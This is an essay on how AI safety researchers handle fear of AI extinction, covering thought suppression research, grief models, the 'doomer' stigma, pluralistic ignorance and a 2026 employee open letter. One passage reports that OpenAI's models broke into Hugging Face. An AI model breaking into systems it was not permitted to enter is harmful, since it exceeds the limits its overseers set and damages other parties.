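Rodriguez said at once that she would turn her fear down a long way, though not to zero, and she didn't have to decide that the danger was smaller than she had thought. Greenberg says that therapists often ask anxious patients to consider the evidence for their fears, which can help someone who takes an unanswered text as a sign that a friend dislikes them. This approach does little for a person who has studied the evidence for years and still thinks the danger is real. The dial may help such a person because they only have to consider how much fear is useful to them.

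Fear cannot be literally proportionate to the danger, because feelings don't keep pace with the number of people at risk. They also don't stay at one level. Greenberg points out that even grief for one beloved person comes in waves. A few days after the death, the mourner may eat breakfast without thinking about the loss, then break down in the afternoon.

Dread and hope can both fit the situation, because the same technology might kill everyone or cure most diseases. Hutchinson suggests that for someone whose child has cancer, hope for a medical breakthrough could easily outweigh every other emotion.

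The distinction makes Muehlhauser's clue less useful, because a person who has deliberately reduced their fear will look much the same as one who never believed in the danger. As more people follow Soares's advice, their calm becomes weaker evidence of what they believe.

People can still disagree about whether they owe the world some sadness. Most people would think something was missing in a son who felt nothing when his mother died, even if grieving would not have helped him or anyone else. Hutchinson sometimes thinks she ought to face the future squarely, "feelings and all", but on reflection she believes her duty is to help improve the world, not to feel its sadness. She compares this to measuring the sun's brightness, which people should do with instruments instead of staring at it and going blind. Someone who thinks caring about humanity includes grieving for it could agree that grief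 is useless and still think she is wrong.

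## Looking away from what is horrifying

Hutchinson believes she owes the world help, not sadness. That leaves her free to look away from the sadness, which she badly wants to do. Her biggest reason for not talking about her feelings is that what might happen horrifies her, and she doesn't want to think about it or upset anyone else. Not wanting to think about it is avoidance, because it protects her from the feeling. But the wish not to upset others can also silence someone who has spent weeks thinking about little besides what might happen.

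### The fear of breaking

Hutchinson is wary of dwelling on her feelings about the future. She worries that it would do lasting damage to her ability to enjoy things and work, though she admits she can't tell whether this is realistic or paranoid. She thinks she could come to terms with many things if she let them sink in, but fears she couldn't come to terms with her son's death.

Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI did something close to what she is afraid of. He pictured how AI could go wrong in his own life, and then spent about two months in tears. His distress seems to have passed, but she can't tell from one man's experience how she would cope.

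She wants a concrete picture of how the future might go, including which dangers people might face and how they could avoid them. But she avoids dwelling on her son's death and on the possibility that AI will cause extreme suffering, which she has hardly looked into. She finds it hard to keep the two apart, because trying to understand the future sometimes gives her a sense that she ought to feel it too. At those times, it helps her to have friends who remind her that her duty is to improve the world.

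She doesn't recommend this for everyone. She writes that some people may want to explore their feelings, because the danger might then seem more real to them, and they might see more clearly what to do about it or find it easier to motivate others.

### Sparing other people

The worry about upsetting others is realistic, since one of Hutchinson's friends felt the danger only after seeing someone else react strongly. That person may not have meant to frighten anyone.

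People may also hide their feelings to protect one another after a death. For *Acute and long-term grief reactions and experiences in parentally cancer-bereaved teenagers*, researchers asked people who had lost a parent to cancer as teenagers, six to nine years earlier, whether they had hidden their grief in the first six months to protect the other parent. A husband and wife can easily do the same with their fear of AI. If both hide it, each seems calm to the other, but neither is less afraid.

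Silence about the danger helps most when the listener has never thought about it or has deliberately stopped thinking about it. A colleague who works on human extinction all day already knows how bad the danger is, and might be upset only by learning how frightened a friend is.

### How avoidance becomes a habit

Suppose a researcher starts reading a paper about how AI might cause extreme suffering, feels sick and closes it. The sick feeling fades within minutes, and because closing the paper brought relief, the researcher will probably close the next one a little sooner. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, which means people do something more often because it removes something unpleasant. In time the researcher may skip such papers altogether, and then the seminars where people discuss them, without ever deciding to.

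The researcher also never finds out what would have happened had they kept reading. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, 2025) describes this as part of the reasoning behind exposure therapy, in which patients deliberately face what they fear. People who avoid a frightening thought can't check whether it is accurate, and they don't get used to it. A patient who faces a fear of something harmless can learn that it is harmless and also become used to it. A researcher who checks whether AI is dangerous may conclude that it is, but could still get used to thinking about it.

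### White bears and real fears

Many people believe that trying not to think about something makes them think about it more. Much of the evidence goes back to an experiment in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wegner, Schneider and colleagues, 1987), in which suppressing a thought seemed to make it rebound. Thirty-four students said aloud whatever came into their heads for five minutes at a time. Half of them first tried not to think of a white bear, and rang a bell whenever they did. They still thought of it more than once a minute. For the next five minutes they tried to think of the bear, and they mentioned it or rang the bell about 22 times. The other students, who tried to think of the bear from the start, mentioned it or rang the bell only about 16 times.

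Wegner later explained this by proposing two mental processes. One finds other things to think about, which takes effort. The other keeps checking, with almost no effort, whether the unwanted thought has returned, and this checking makes the thought easier to bring to mind. When a person stops making the effort, or is too busy to keep it up, the thought comes back.

The rebound has looked weaker as more studies have appeared. Abramowitz, Tolin and Street (2001), in a review also called *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression*, found a small to moderate effect. Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020) combined 31 studies in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* and found an effect of 0.19 standard deviations. After they corrected for journals' tendency to publish small studies only when the results are striking, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero.

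While people were trying to suppress a thought, they had it much less often than people who were deliberately concentrating on it, by 1.38 standard deviations. But when both groups also had to memorise a string of numbers or work against the clock, the people suppressing the thought had it more often, by 0.34 standard deviations. If the same is true outside the laboratory, safety researchers will find it hardest to keep extinction out of their minds when they are rushing to meet a deadline.

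The white bear experiments asked students to suppress a thought that isn't frightening, and the instructions were vague. According to *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* (2024), a student told not to think of a bear could have blocked out every thought, pictured a pink elephant, repeated a tune or daydreamed about dinner, and some of these methods work better than others.

A more relevant experiment used people's own fears. In *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, Mamat and Anderson (2023) studied 120 adults from 16 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. The participants listed future events they feared, along with neutral and hopeful ones, and chose a cue word for each. They then saw some of the cues for four seconds at a time, and had to recognise the event and stop themselves from imagining it. They did this 36 times per event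 over three days. Sixty-one participants practised on fears and the other 59 on neutral events.

Afterwards, the suppressed fears were less vivid and less upsetting. Six of the 61 people found them more vivid, but five said the same of fears they had not practised on, so suppression was probably not the cause. Mental health improved slightly more in the group that practised on fears, and the most anxious people in that group improved most. Three months later the two groups no longer differed overall, although the people who were most anxious at the start still tended to show the largest gains.

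The participants had to acknowledge each fear before they blocked the images, much as Hutchinson accepts that her son might die but refuses to picture it. The result is stronger evidence for her approach than the white bear study is against it. But the participants practised for only three days, and none had a job that required them to imagine what they feared.

Clinicians still have reasons to be cautious. Niczyporuk concludes that suppression can work in healthy people but fails in people with post-traumatic stress disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder, who keep having the thoughts they try to push away. Many studies have also linked suppression to depression and anxiety. But the questionnaire they usually rely on mixes questions about trying to suppress thoughts with questions about having unwanted ones. When researchers separated the two, poor mental health was mostly linked to having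 the thoughts, and people with more horrible thoughts have more to suppress.

Niczyporuk also distinguishes suppressing a thought as it arises from avoiding whatever might provoke it. The experiments tested only suppression, so they can't show whether leaving a paper unread for years harms a researcher.

### Facing a fear and checking on it

Some people who fear AI seem to seek out information about the danger rather than avoid it. In *an appeal to people who are smarter than me please help me*, a literature graduate on the EA Forum describes spending "every free second" looking up timelines and estimates of doom from anyone who sounds vaguely credible. Some of these people say that everyone will die within three years, and others say that there is nothing to worry about. The graduate compares this to getting diagnoses from about 30 doctors.

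Spencer Greenberg explained to 80,000 Hours why reading as much as the graduate did about a fear often doesn't calm people down, even if facing fears generally helps. A friend of his is terrified of flying but flies regularly. Before each trip, the friend constantly checks the weather, and unless it is perfect, he cancels or travels another way. He learns only that flying is safe for someone who watches the forecast obsessively and boards under a clear sky, so he stays anxious however often he flies. Greenberg thinks that people who constantly check stressful news are doing much the same.

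Luisa Rodriguez raised the objection that flying is pretty safe and existential risks are not. Her own answer was that following every development in AI doesn't make anyone safer. Greenberg's rough guess was that at least 97% of the time, a person who checks the news is only reminded of a danger they already knew about.

By the same reasoning, someone who wanted to become less afraid would have to think about the possibility of extinction for a while and then not look anything up. They might learn that they can bear the thought without knowing the latest estimate, though they wouldn't learn that AI is safe.

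People who work on AI do need some of the news. Greenberg suggests they choose a few sources they trust and ignore the rest. Once they know anything important will reach them, they can stop watching for it. For general news, he subscribes to a service that sends him one story a day. He points out that many people open social media to escape a stressful thought, and then find something else there to stress about.

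### Macy's case against looking away

Joanna Macy, a scholar of Buddhism who ran workshops for people in despair about nuclear war, thought looking away did serious harm. *What Deadens Heart and Mind?*, a chapter of her book with Molly Brown, *Coming Back to Life*, lists what stops people from feeling and acting on their "pain for the world". The table compares that list with the reasons in Hutchinson's essay.

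| Macy and Brown's list | What they mean by it | Nearest reason in Hutchinson's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of pain | People expect to fall apart or never stop hurting | Fear that she would break |
| Fear of despair | Life might lose its meaning | – |
| Spiritual traps | People see distress as something to rise above | – |
| Fear of not fitting in | Sadness looks weak, and nobody wants to be a "prophet of doom" | Fear of sounding extreme |
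| Distrust of one's own intelligence | People fear a debate that needs facts they don't have | – |
| Fear of guilt | People suspect that they are part of the problem | – |
| Fear of distressing loved ones | People want to shield their families, above all their children | Not wanting to upset others |
| Seeing oneself as separate | People can't believe that they suffer on behalf of the world | – |
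| Hijacked attention | Phones and constant messages leave no time to reflect | – |
| Fear of powerlessness | People avoid problems that they can't solve | – |
| Fear of knowing and speaking | People fear punishment or ridicule | Fear of sounding crazy |

Macy and Brown also blame the mass media, insecure jobs, lack of time and violence in society.

Hutchinson doesn't mention guilt or powerlessness as reasons for silence. Her readers are mostly trying to do something about the danger, so they may feel less powerless than the general public, though some employees of AI companies may well feel guilty. She gives reasons that Macy and Brown don't, such as not knowing what she feels, having no script and being afraid of sounding callous. These don't fit easily into their list because Macy and Brown assume that the pain is already there and something is blocking it, so someone who feels nothing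 about extinction would count as repressed.

They would also disagree with Valentine, the LessWrong writer who thinks terror about AI usually covers up some other pain. They complain that Western culture treats distress about the world as a neurosis, perhaps rooted in early trauma, when it is natural and healthy. They also warn that parents who say nothing in order to protect their children may seem not to know what is happening or not to care.

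In their view, people who refuse to feel this pain also feel less love and pleasure, so repression is not a "local anesthetic". They also think less clearly, because they shut out information that might upset them. In *The Greatest Danger* (2008), Macy calls this deadening, or psychic numbing, a greater danger than climate chaos or permanent war. Hutchinson fears breaking, but Macy thinks falling apart "is not such a bad thing", because it breaks a person's defences and assumptions, not the person.

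Macy offers no evidence on how many people recover after falling apart, and those who came to her workshops had presumably chosen to face their despair. The best experiment on the question suggests that blocking fear does not dull everything else, at least in the short run. Mamat and Anderson trained people to block their fears, and the participants' well-being rose. But three days of practice may be too short to show what years of repression would do.

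Another weakness of interpreting all silence as denial is that it doesn't distinguish people who are afraid to consider a claim from people who have considered it and disagree. Macy and Brown, for example, say that Americans avoid discussing a "mountain of evidence" about the 9/11 attacks that the official commission left out, and compare them to a child who dares not mention a parent's drinking. But many people don't discuss it because they have no reason to think the official account is wrong.

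### Moving between facing a loss and leaving it

Psychologists who study grief have a more forgiving view of looking away. In 1999 Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut proposed that bereaved people cope with two kinds of stress, one from the loss itself and the other from having to build a life without the dead person. *My Tears Have Been My Food, Both Day and Night*, an article on the theology and psychology of grief, gives the example of someone who mourns his grandmother but must also work out who will buy the groceries and do the taxes. Stroebe and Schut think mourners need to confront the loss at some times and avoid it at others, and they call this movement back and forth oscillation.

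*Development and evaluation of the Good Grief program for young people* draws on this model and counts distraction from grief as part of adjusting to life after a loss. In *How Do Drug-Death-Bereaved Parents Adjust to Life Without the Deceased?*, parents describe going back and forth between active grieving and everyday activities, which for some include their jobs.

George Bonanno's research suggests that dwelling on a loss too much or avoiding it too much may be a bad sign. *Resilience in Cancer Patients*, a review, summarises a study in which Bonanno and colleagues questioned 68 bereaved Americans and 78 bereaved people in China, 4 and 18 months after the death. Among the Americans, both those who did more to process their grief and those who deliberately avoided it tended to be worse off later. Bonanno has also found that people most commonly go on functioning well after a loss or trauma,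 so those who feel little after a death are not necessarily hiding something from themselves.

Other results are less favorable to avoidance. *Avoidant and Approach-Oriented Coping Strategies, Meaning Making, and Mental Health* (2025) followed people who had lost someone to suicide or a drug overdose. Those who coped through denial, distraction and giving up on their problems had more prolonged grief and more traumatic stress later on. Those who sought support and tried to confront their problems did better. But people in more pain may also avoid more, so avoidance may not have caused all of the difference.

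Distraction can probably be both part of a healthy recovery and a cause of prolonged grief only if its effect depends on whether people come back to the loss afterwards. Researchers have trouble testing this. The questionnaire in *Meaning and coping orientation of bereaved parents* asks parents to rate statements such as "I dwell on my sorrow" and "I try to look ahead" from 1 to 5. A mother who gives both a 3 might move between them every day or always feel a little of each, and her answers wouldn't show which. The researchers acknowledge that this movement back and forth, known as oscillation, is "notoriously difficult to measure".

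The model also fits extinction imperfectly. Psychologists have applied it less often to the time before a death, according to *'I'm tired of justifying why my life has stopped'* (2026), a study of young people caring for someone at the end of life. If AI kills everyone, nobody will have a life to rebuild, but until then people still have groceries to buy and work to do. Hutchinson's friend who compares his situation to crossing a glass bridge, mostly looking ahead and occasionally down, is behaving much as Stroebe and Schut would expect a mourner to.

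### When looking away distorts judgement

A researcher can refuse to picture a child's death without making any mistakes at work. But a researcher who decides which projects to fund and can't bear to read about futures of extreme suffering will probably give those futures no weight, and may come to believe that they had judged them unlikely. Julia Wise's argument for having children also leaves out futures worse than death, as she admits.

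Hutchinson wants to measure the danger with instruments, as people measure the sun's brightness. But people often estimate the risk of extinction by their own judgement, which may be wrong if they have never looked at the danger. Joe Carlsmith, for example, found his first estimate too low once he properly imagined facing machines far more capable than people. A researcher might need to spend an hour carefully imagining a scenario to estimate its likelihood well, but wouldn't need to feel its full horror every day. Someone who can't manage that could ask a colleague to do it, and tell people who rely on their conclusions which scenarios they left out.

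Some people think avoidance has already distorted the field's judgement. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used AI models to extract arguments about AI from almost eight years of long interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. It found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic. Six speakers made some version of the argument that denial and complacency delay work on safety. In the models' summary, people don't feel the danger in their gut, and researchers and institutions take too few precautions because the risks unsettle them and they turn to wishful thinking, self-censorship or denial. The models merged several people's arguments, so each speaker may have made only part of this one.

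The more common pessimistic argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a superintelligent AI might pursue goals that leave no place for humans. Some optimists also gave psychological explanations for the fear of AI. Two attributed it to a century of stories about robots taking over, and one to the wounded status of men used to being the cleverest person around. Koçak and colleagues don't judge whether any of these arguments is sound. People on either side can accuse the other of wishful or fearful thinking without showing that the other side is wrong about AI.

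The argument about denial also combines two problems. Researchers in denial misjudge the danger, while those who censor themselves may judge it correctly but mislead everyone else.

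## Fear of seeming extreme or callous

Many people who censor themselves about AI worry about how they will come across. A biomedicine graduate who had followed the debate since 2023 joined LessWrong to comment on Soares's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). The graduate felt "blood chilling dread" at headlines about AI, had trouble expressing it, and admired people who raised a subject so hard to discuss "without sounding condescending, apathetic or crazy".

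Hutchinson's list of reasons for silence includes both the fear of sounding extreme and the fear of sounding callous. Together these create a double bind, because someone who shows strong feeling about extinction can seem hysterical, while someone who stays calm can seem cold or, by the argument from missing moods, not to believe what they are saying.

However much worry people express, some listeners may find it extreme or callous, because listeners judge it by their own estimate of the danger. Someone who puts the risk at zero may find mild worry eccentric, while someone who puts it at 50% may find the same worry callous.

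### How the press treated one resignation

On 9 February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who led the Safeguards Research Team at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving and posted a letter he had shared with colleagues. He wrote that "the world is in peril" because of many connected crises, not just AI and bioweapons. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was, for himself and for the company, to let values govern actions. The letter ended with a poem. Sharma hoped to take a poetry degree, and planned to move back to Britain and become "invisible" for a while. According to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*, the letter drew more than 7 million views.

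Some outlets treated Sharma's warning soberly. The Independent's *AI safety expert quits Anthropic* quoted long passages and did not comment on the style. heise's *AI security expert resigns from Anthropic, says the world is in danger* called the warning cryptic, but set it beside the resignation of an OpenAI researcher who objected to advertising in ChatGPT, and treated the two resignations as raising similar concerns. Business Today (2026) discussed Sharma's suggestion that humanity's technical power is outgrowing its moral foresight. Frankie Elliott's report for LBC led with an AI safety boss who had quit his job "to write poetry".

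Others were scornful. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* called it "one of the wackiest letters you'll ever read", wondered whether Sharma's stock had just vested, and quoted an X user who thought the letter had "main character energy (and footnotes)". Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* found it "painfully devoid of specifics" and remarked that people often use such resignations to promote themselves, though any self-interested motive Sharma had did not seem to involve AI.

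Sharma's dramatic warning did not protect him from suspicions about his motives. Strong language can look like a performance rather than a sign that the speaker means it.

The case is weaker evidence that people get punished for showing fear, because Sharma never wrote that he was afraid, and his critics mostly disliked the letter's vagueness and literary flourishes, including a citation of a book on "CosmoErotic Humanism". A short letter saying that he was frightened, and of what, might have been received better. But a colleague considering a similar statement would probably remember the jokes longer than The Independent's polite summary.

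### The "doomer" label

The journalist Jasmine Sun interviews researchers at the leading AI companies off the record. In June 2026 she told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that people who want AI to advance as fast as possible have turned "doomer" into almost a slur for anyone who wants to slow or regulate it. She said they use it to suggest a gloomy, passive person who would have opposed the Industrial Revolution. The written summary of the interview calls "doomer" Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, which is stronger than anything Sun says in the published extracts.

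Sun thinks the label "doomer" mainly affects what young people do with their lives, because it makes caution look like the opposite of building things. She says it has been an "extremely effective insult" in Washington. According to the summary, technical safety research is less stigmatized, partly because eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned of the danger.

The same researchers could sound quite gloomy in private. When Sun asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades, almost all of them, whatever their politics, said they had no idea and that it was a really scary time. They were talking about jobs rather than extinction, but they did admit to a stranger that the near future frightened them.

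Others report that the stigma once threatened careers. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* quotes the computer scientist Jeff Clune, who said it had been "almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried". PauseAI also recalls people laughing on camera when the subject first came up at the White House. PauseAI is a campaign group that wants sympathy for people who speak out, and it doesn't try to measure how many of them suffered for doing so.

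### Whether shame puts listeners off

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks worried people are partly responsible for how others react to them. He argues that listeners are very good at picking up social cues, so they learn to see the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful when the speaker seems ashamed of it. He thinks they are more likely to take the threat seriously if the speaker treats it as obvious and serious.

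Soares describes a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to say what they really thought. The boldest guest suggested that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that they had much bigger worries, and that superintelligence might start wiping people out in as little as three years.

His main evidence is the early response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People with a slight personal connection to them, such as a friend of a friend, also responded well. But few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress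 praised the book privately, but none would yet do so publicly.

This shows that some influential people will accept a blunt warning, but not that shame puts listeners off, because everyone received the same confident book and there was no apologetic version to compare it with. One person who replied to Soares similarly took the dinner as evidence about which beliefs go over well, not about how to express them. Another argued that Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares answered that officials' staff had received him well as early as the summer of 2023, and gave much of the credit to people who had been speaking plainly since then.

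Some experimental evidence from outside AI supports him. In 1978 Bonnie Erickson, Allan Lind and colleagues gave people the same courtroom testimony in either a direct style or a hesitant, heavily hedged one, and people found the direct witness more credible. But the witness was describing an ordinary event, whereas confidence about the end of the world may remind listeners of a street preacher. One commenter advised people to state their concerns plainly but acknowledge that the listener might not find them obvious, since otherwise the listener may feel there is no polite way to disagree.

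Soares also thinks mild proposals make worried people look insincere. He advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports, to talk openly about extinction. They didn't, and the governor vetoed the bill. Soares asks why anyone who believed everybody was going to die would ask for annual reports, and thinks listeners notice when something is "fishy". A friend who helped write the bill thought it failed because it was already slightly too controversial, and Soares admits that the veto fits both explanations.

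### When concern for the future sounds cold

Calm speakers who are longtermists risk seeming even more callous, because they think the deaths of everyone now alive would be the smaller part of the loss. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose papers did much to make existential risk an academic subject, estimated in 2013 that the future could contain at least 10 million billion people even if humanity never left the Earth. Today's eight billion are less than a millionth of that number. From this estimate, Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million people.

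Critics also quote two of Bostrom's phrases. In a 2002 paper he listed past disasters, including Chernobyl, both world wars and AIDS, and wrote that from the perspective of humankind as a whole even the worst of them were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He has described a collapse of civilisation from which humanity could recover as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind".

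Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, attacked this way of thinking in two 2021 essays in *Current Affairs* and *Aeon*. Torres argued that it makes almost any disaster that humanity survives look trivial, including the harm climate change does to the world's poorest people. Torres also feared that someone who expected a future of such enormous value might excuse terrible acts to protect it.

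Longtermists have several replies. The 2002 passage calls the disasters tragic for the people they affected, and it compares their effects on humanity's long-term fate, not how much anyone should mourn them. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill rejects the idea that people may violate others' rights for the sake of a better distant future. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2022 that people usually don't need to mention the distant future, because if AI might kill everyone within a few decades, the danger to the listener and everyone they love is reason enough to act.

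The first two replies answer the charge that longtermism is immoral better than the worry that it sounds cold. Most people who answered Schubert and colleagues' plain question did not see extinction as uniquely bad. A longtermist who says it is uniquely bad is in effect saying that the last 1.6 billion deaths would make more difference than the first 6.4 billion. The longtermist has a good explanation, which is that extinction would also prevent all future generations from being born, but listeners may stop paying attention before they hear it.

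Alexander's advice works better in conversation, though it asks longtermists to leave out what they consider the worst part.

Some people in AI seem indifferent to what happens to humans. Qureshi's guest, Sun, went for a walk with someone very influential who was much more interested in what AIs would be doing with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. Someone else at a conference worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be in charge. Sun doesn't think most people at AI companies hold such views, but a listener who has met one person who does may misunderstand a safety researcher who talks about the next billion years.

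### Thinking that nobody else is worried

People's fear of sounding extreme depends on what they think their listeners believe, and they can be wrong. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately feel something but wrongly think the others don't. Each stays quiet to fit in, and the others take the silence to mean that nobody is concerned.

Geiger and Swim studied this among students at Pennsylvania State University in *Climate of silence* (2016). Most students in a preliminary survey were at least cautious about climate change, but in another group of 89, only 30% realised that most of their fellow students were concerned.

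For their main survey, Geiger and Swim recruited 305 students who did not doubt climate change. Each had looked at graphs showing different spreads of opinion and picked the one they thought matched the student body. Six weeks later, they imagined that they were working on a group project in the library and the conversation turned to the weather. They rated how likely they would be to bring up climate change, from −2 (very unlikely) to 2 (very likely), and what impression they would make.

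| What the student thought about other students | Average willingness to bring it up |
|---|---|
| Most are concerned (correct) | −0.23 |
| Most are disengaged | −0.40 |
| Opinion is polarised | −0.44 |
| Most doubt climate change | −0.85 |

Only the gap between the top and bottom rows was statistically significant. Students who thought others were doubtful also expected to seem less competent, but not to be less liked. Expecting to seem less competent accounted for only about a seventh of the gap in willingness to speak. Even students who correctly thought most others shared their concern were slightly unlikely to speak.

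Geiger and Swim then ran an experiment with 194 students, who came to a classroom in groups and gave their opinions on climate change with electronic clickers. The researchers showed them a fake graph of the room's answers, which showed either that most people there were concerned or that most were not, then told them they would soon discuss the subject in small groups. Concerned students were more willing to take part if they thought the room agreed with them. So were doubters, which means that correcting a false impression can silence a minority while it encourages the majority.

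A larger and more realistic test was less encouraging. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,653 adults in 11 countries. People in every country underestimated, by about 8 to 21 percentage points, how many of their fellow citizens accepted that humans cause climate change. Telling some participants the true figure for their country barely raised their willingness to express their opinion (by an estimated 0.05, 90% interval −0.02 to 0.11) and had almost no other effect.

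The two results may be compatible, because the Pennsylvania students saw a graph describing the people they were about to talk to, while the earlier survey found that beliefs about the American public made no difference to people's willingness to speak. People seem to care more about the opinions of those they are talking to than about national opinion. If the same holds for AI, a poll in which most American voters call the technology a threat would do little to reassure a nervous researcher, who would need to know how the rest of the team feels.

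Nobody seems to have measured pluralistic ignorance inside the AI safety community. Members constantly exchange probabilities and dates, so they know a lot about one another's beliefs and are more likely to be mistaken about one another's feelings. Researchers could check by asking the staff of one organisation how frightened they are and how frightened they think their colleagues are. If most were frightened but thought that few others were, that would be pluralistic ignorance. People would talk about fear just as little if few were frightened and everyone knew it, but they wouldn't be hiding anything.

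### Ten people waiting for one another

People can also stay silent when they guess correctly that others feel the same, because nobody wants to speak first. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) explains how this can happen. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before the benefits of joining in start to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. His best-known example is a riot, in which he calls those who will start without anyone else "instigators".

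Suppose ten colleagues are frightened, and each will say so once enough of the others have. Two of them need one other person to speak first, and the other eight need two, three and so on, up to nine. Nobody speaks, because everyone is waiting for someone else. Now suppose one of the first two becomes willing to speak without waiting. The other then speaks too, which is enough for the colleague who needed two, and so on until all ten have admitted that they are frightened.

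| Thresholds | Average | How many speak |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | None |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | Ten |
| 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | Two |

In the last group, two people speak and the other eight stay silent, because the next colleague would speak only after three others had. Everyone in all three groups is equally frightened, but an outsider would probably conclude that two people in this office were frightened and eight were fine. The number who speak is therefore a poor guide to how many are frightened.

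The thresholds can change. If the first person to speak is treated the way PC Gamer treated Sharma, the others may decide they need more people to speak before them than they had thought. They may need fewer if a respected manager goes first and nobody laughs.

### Whether speaking became cheaper in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. The letter had 1,134 signatories that day (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*), more than 1,200 by the next afternoon (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026).

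The organisers had presumably collected most of the first day's names before publishing, which avoids the problem of the ten colleagues because nobody has to go first if a thousand people appear at once. Two signatories described the letter in similar terms in their comments, which *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves with the first day's list. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, writes that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner of Google writes that coordination becomes possible once people in the United States and China, and at the different companies, can all see that the others also want to slow down.

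Signing was also fairly safe. Dario Amodei signed the letter, so an Anthropic engineer who signed was publicly agreeing with their own chief executive. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division also signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. They may have had reasons unrelated to stigma, such as wanting to avoid harassment or not wanting to seem to speak for their employer. TheZvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a rough count by Andrew Trask in which the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The other employees may have disagreed with the letter, never seen it or preferred to keep quiet.

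The letter was also worded cautiously. It warned that AI might advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", but it did not mention extinction and did not ask for a slowdown yet. TheZvi thinks it was deliberately vague about the danger so that more people could sign, and approves. Soares complained that it was "softpedaling". In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already signed a one-sentence statement, quoted by TIME, that called for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI". The 2026 letter was new in that so many ordinary employees joined their bosses in asking for a way to slow down.

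Whether they did so because speaking out had become less risky is harder to say. Only a week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), this rattled even Sam Altman. Some employees may have signed because they were more worried than before, and would have signed even if the risk had not changed. The letter probably made speaking out less risky for whoever came next, since it is hard to dismiss a view as a crank's when Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist have put their names to something close to it.

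### A risk is easier to state than a feeling

TheZvi wrote that the letter showed many employees were "terrified" of what might happen next. The letter doesn't describe anyone's feelings, and The Decoder noted that the signatories disagreed with one another.

Seventy of the first day's signatories added a comment. Most argued about races between companies, international agreements or the need for more time, but a few said outright that they were scared. David Clyde of OpenAI felt "quite afraid" of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon, and Max Kaufmann of Anthropic was "personally quite scared of the pace of progress". Another Anthropic employee, writing anonymously, said that society was not prepared for AI, "and that terrifies me". A Google employee, also anonymous, wanted their children to have full lives instead of being wiped out.

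The others' comments are not evidence that they felt nothing or were hiding their feelings, since people comment on a policy letter to make arguments. Several wrote "I worry" or "I fear", but only as an ordinary way to introduce a prediction. Even if the letter made it easier to admit fear, very few people did so that day.

Senior people also mostly described the risks rather than their feelings about them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a technical judgement in September when he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Altman came closer to describing a feeling when he called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally".

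Soares asks only for the courage to name the danger plainly. One of his examples is telling someone that AI is their most likely cause of death. A researcher could calmly say that to a senator without ever having told a colleague that they were frightened.

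## How technical discussion keeps feelings out

Even a researcher who would tell a senator that AI may kill everyone gets few natural chances at work to mention being frightened. Nobody in AI safety forbids it, but people expect one another to discuss the danger in certain ways, mostly for good reasons. A remark like "I can't sleep because of this" doesn't fit easily into any of them.

### What the forums ask of writers

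In its guide to norms, the EA Forum asks for writing that is kind, honest and relevant. Moderators may delete unnecessary rudeness and warn or ban the person responsible. A frightened person can say so without breaking these rules, and honesty might even require it, since the Forum asks people to give the true reasons behind their beliefs as far as they can. But it also tells them not to mislead or manipulate, and encourages them to inform readers rather than persuade them. A post designed to frighten people could go against that guidance even if everything in it were true.

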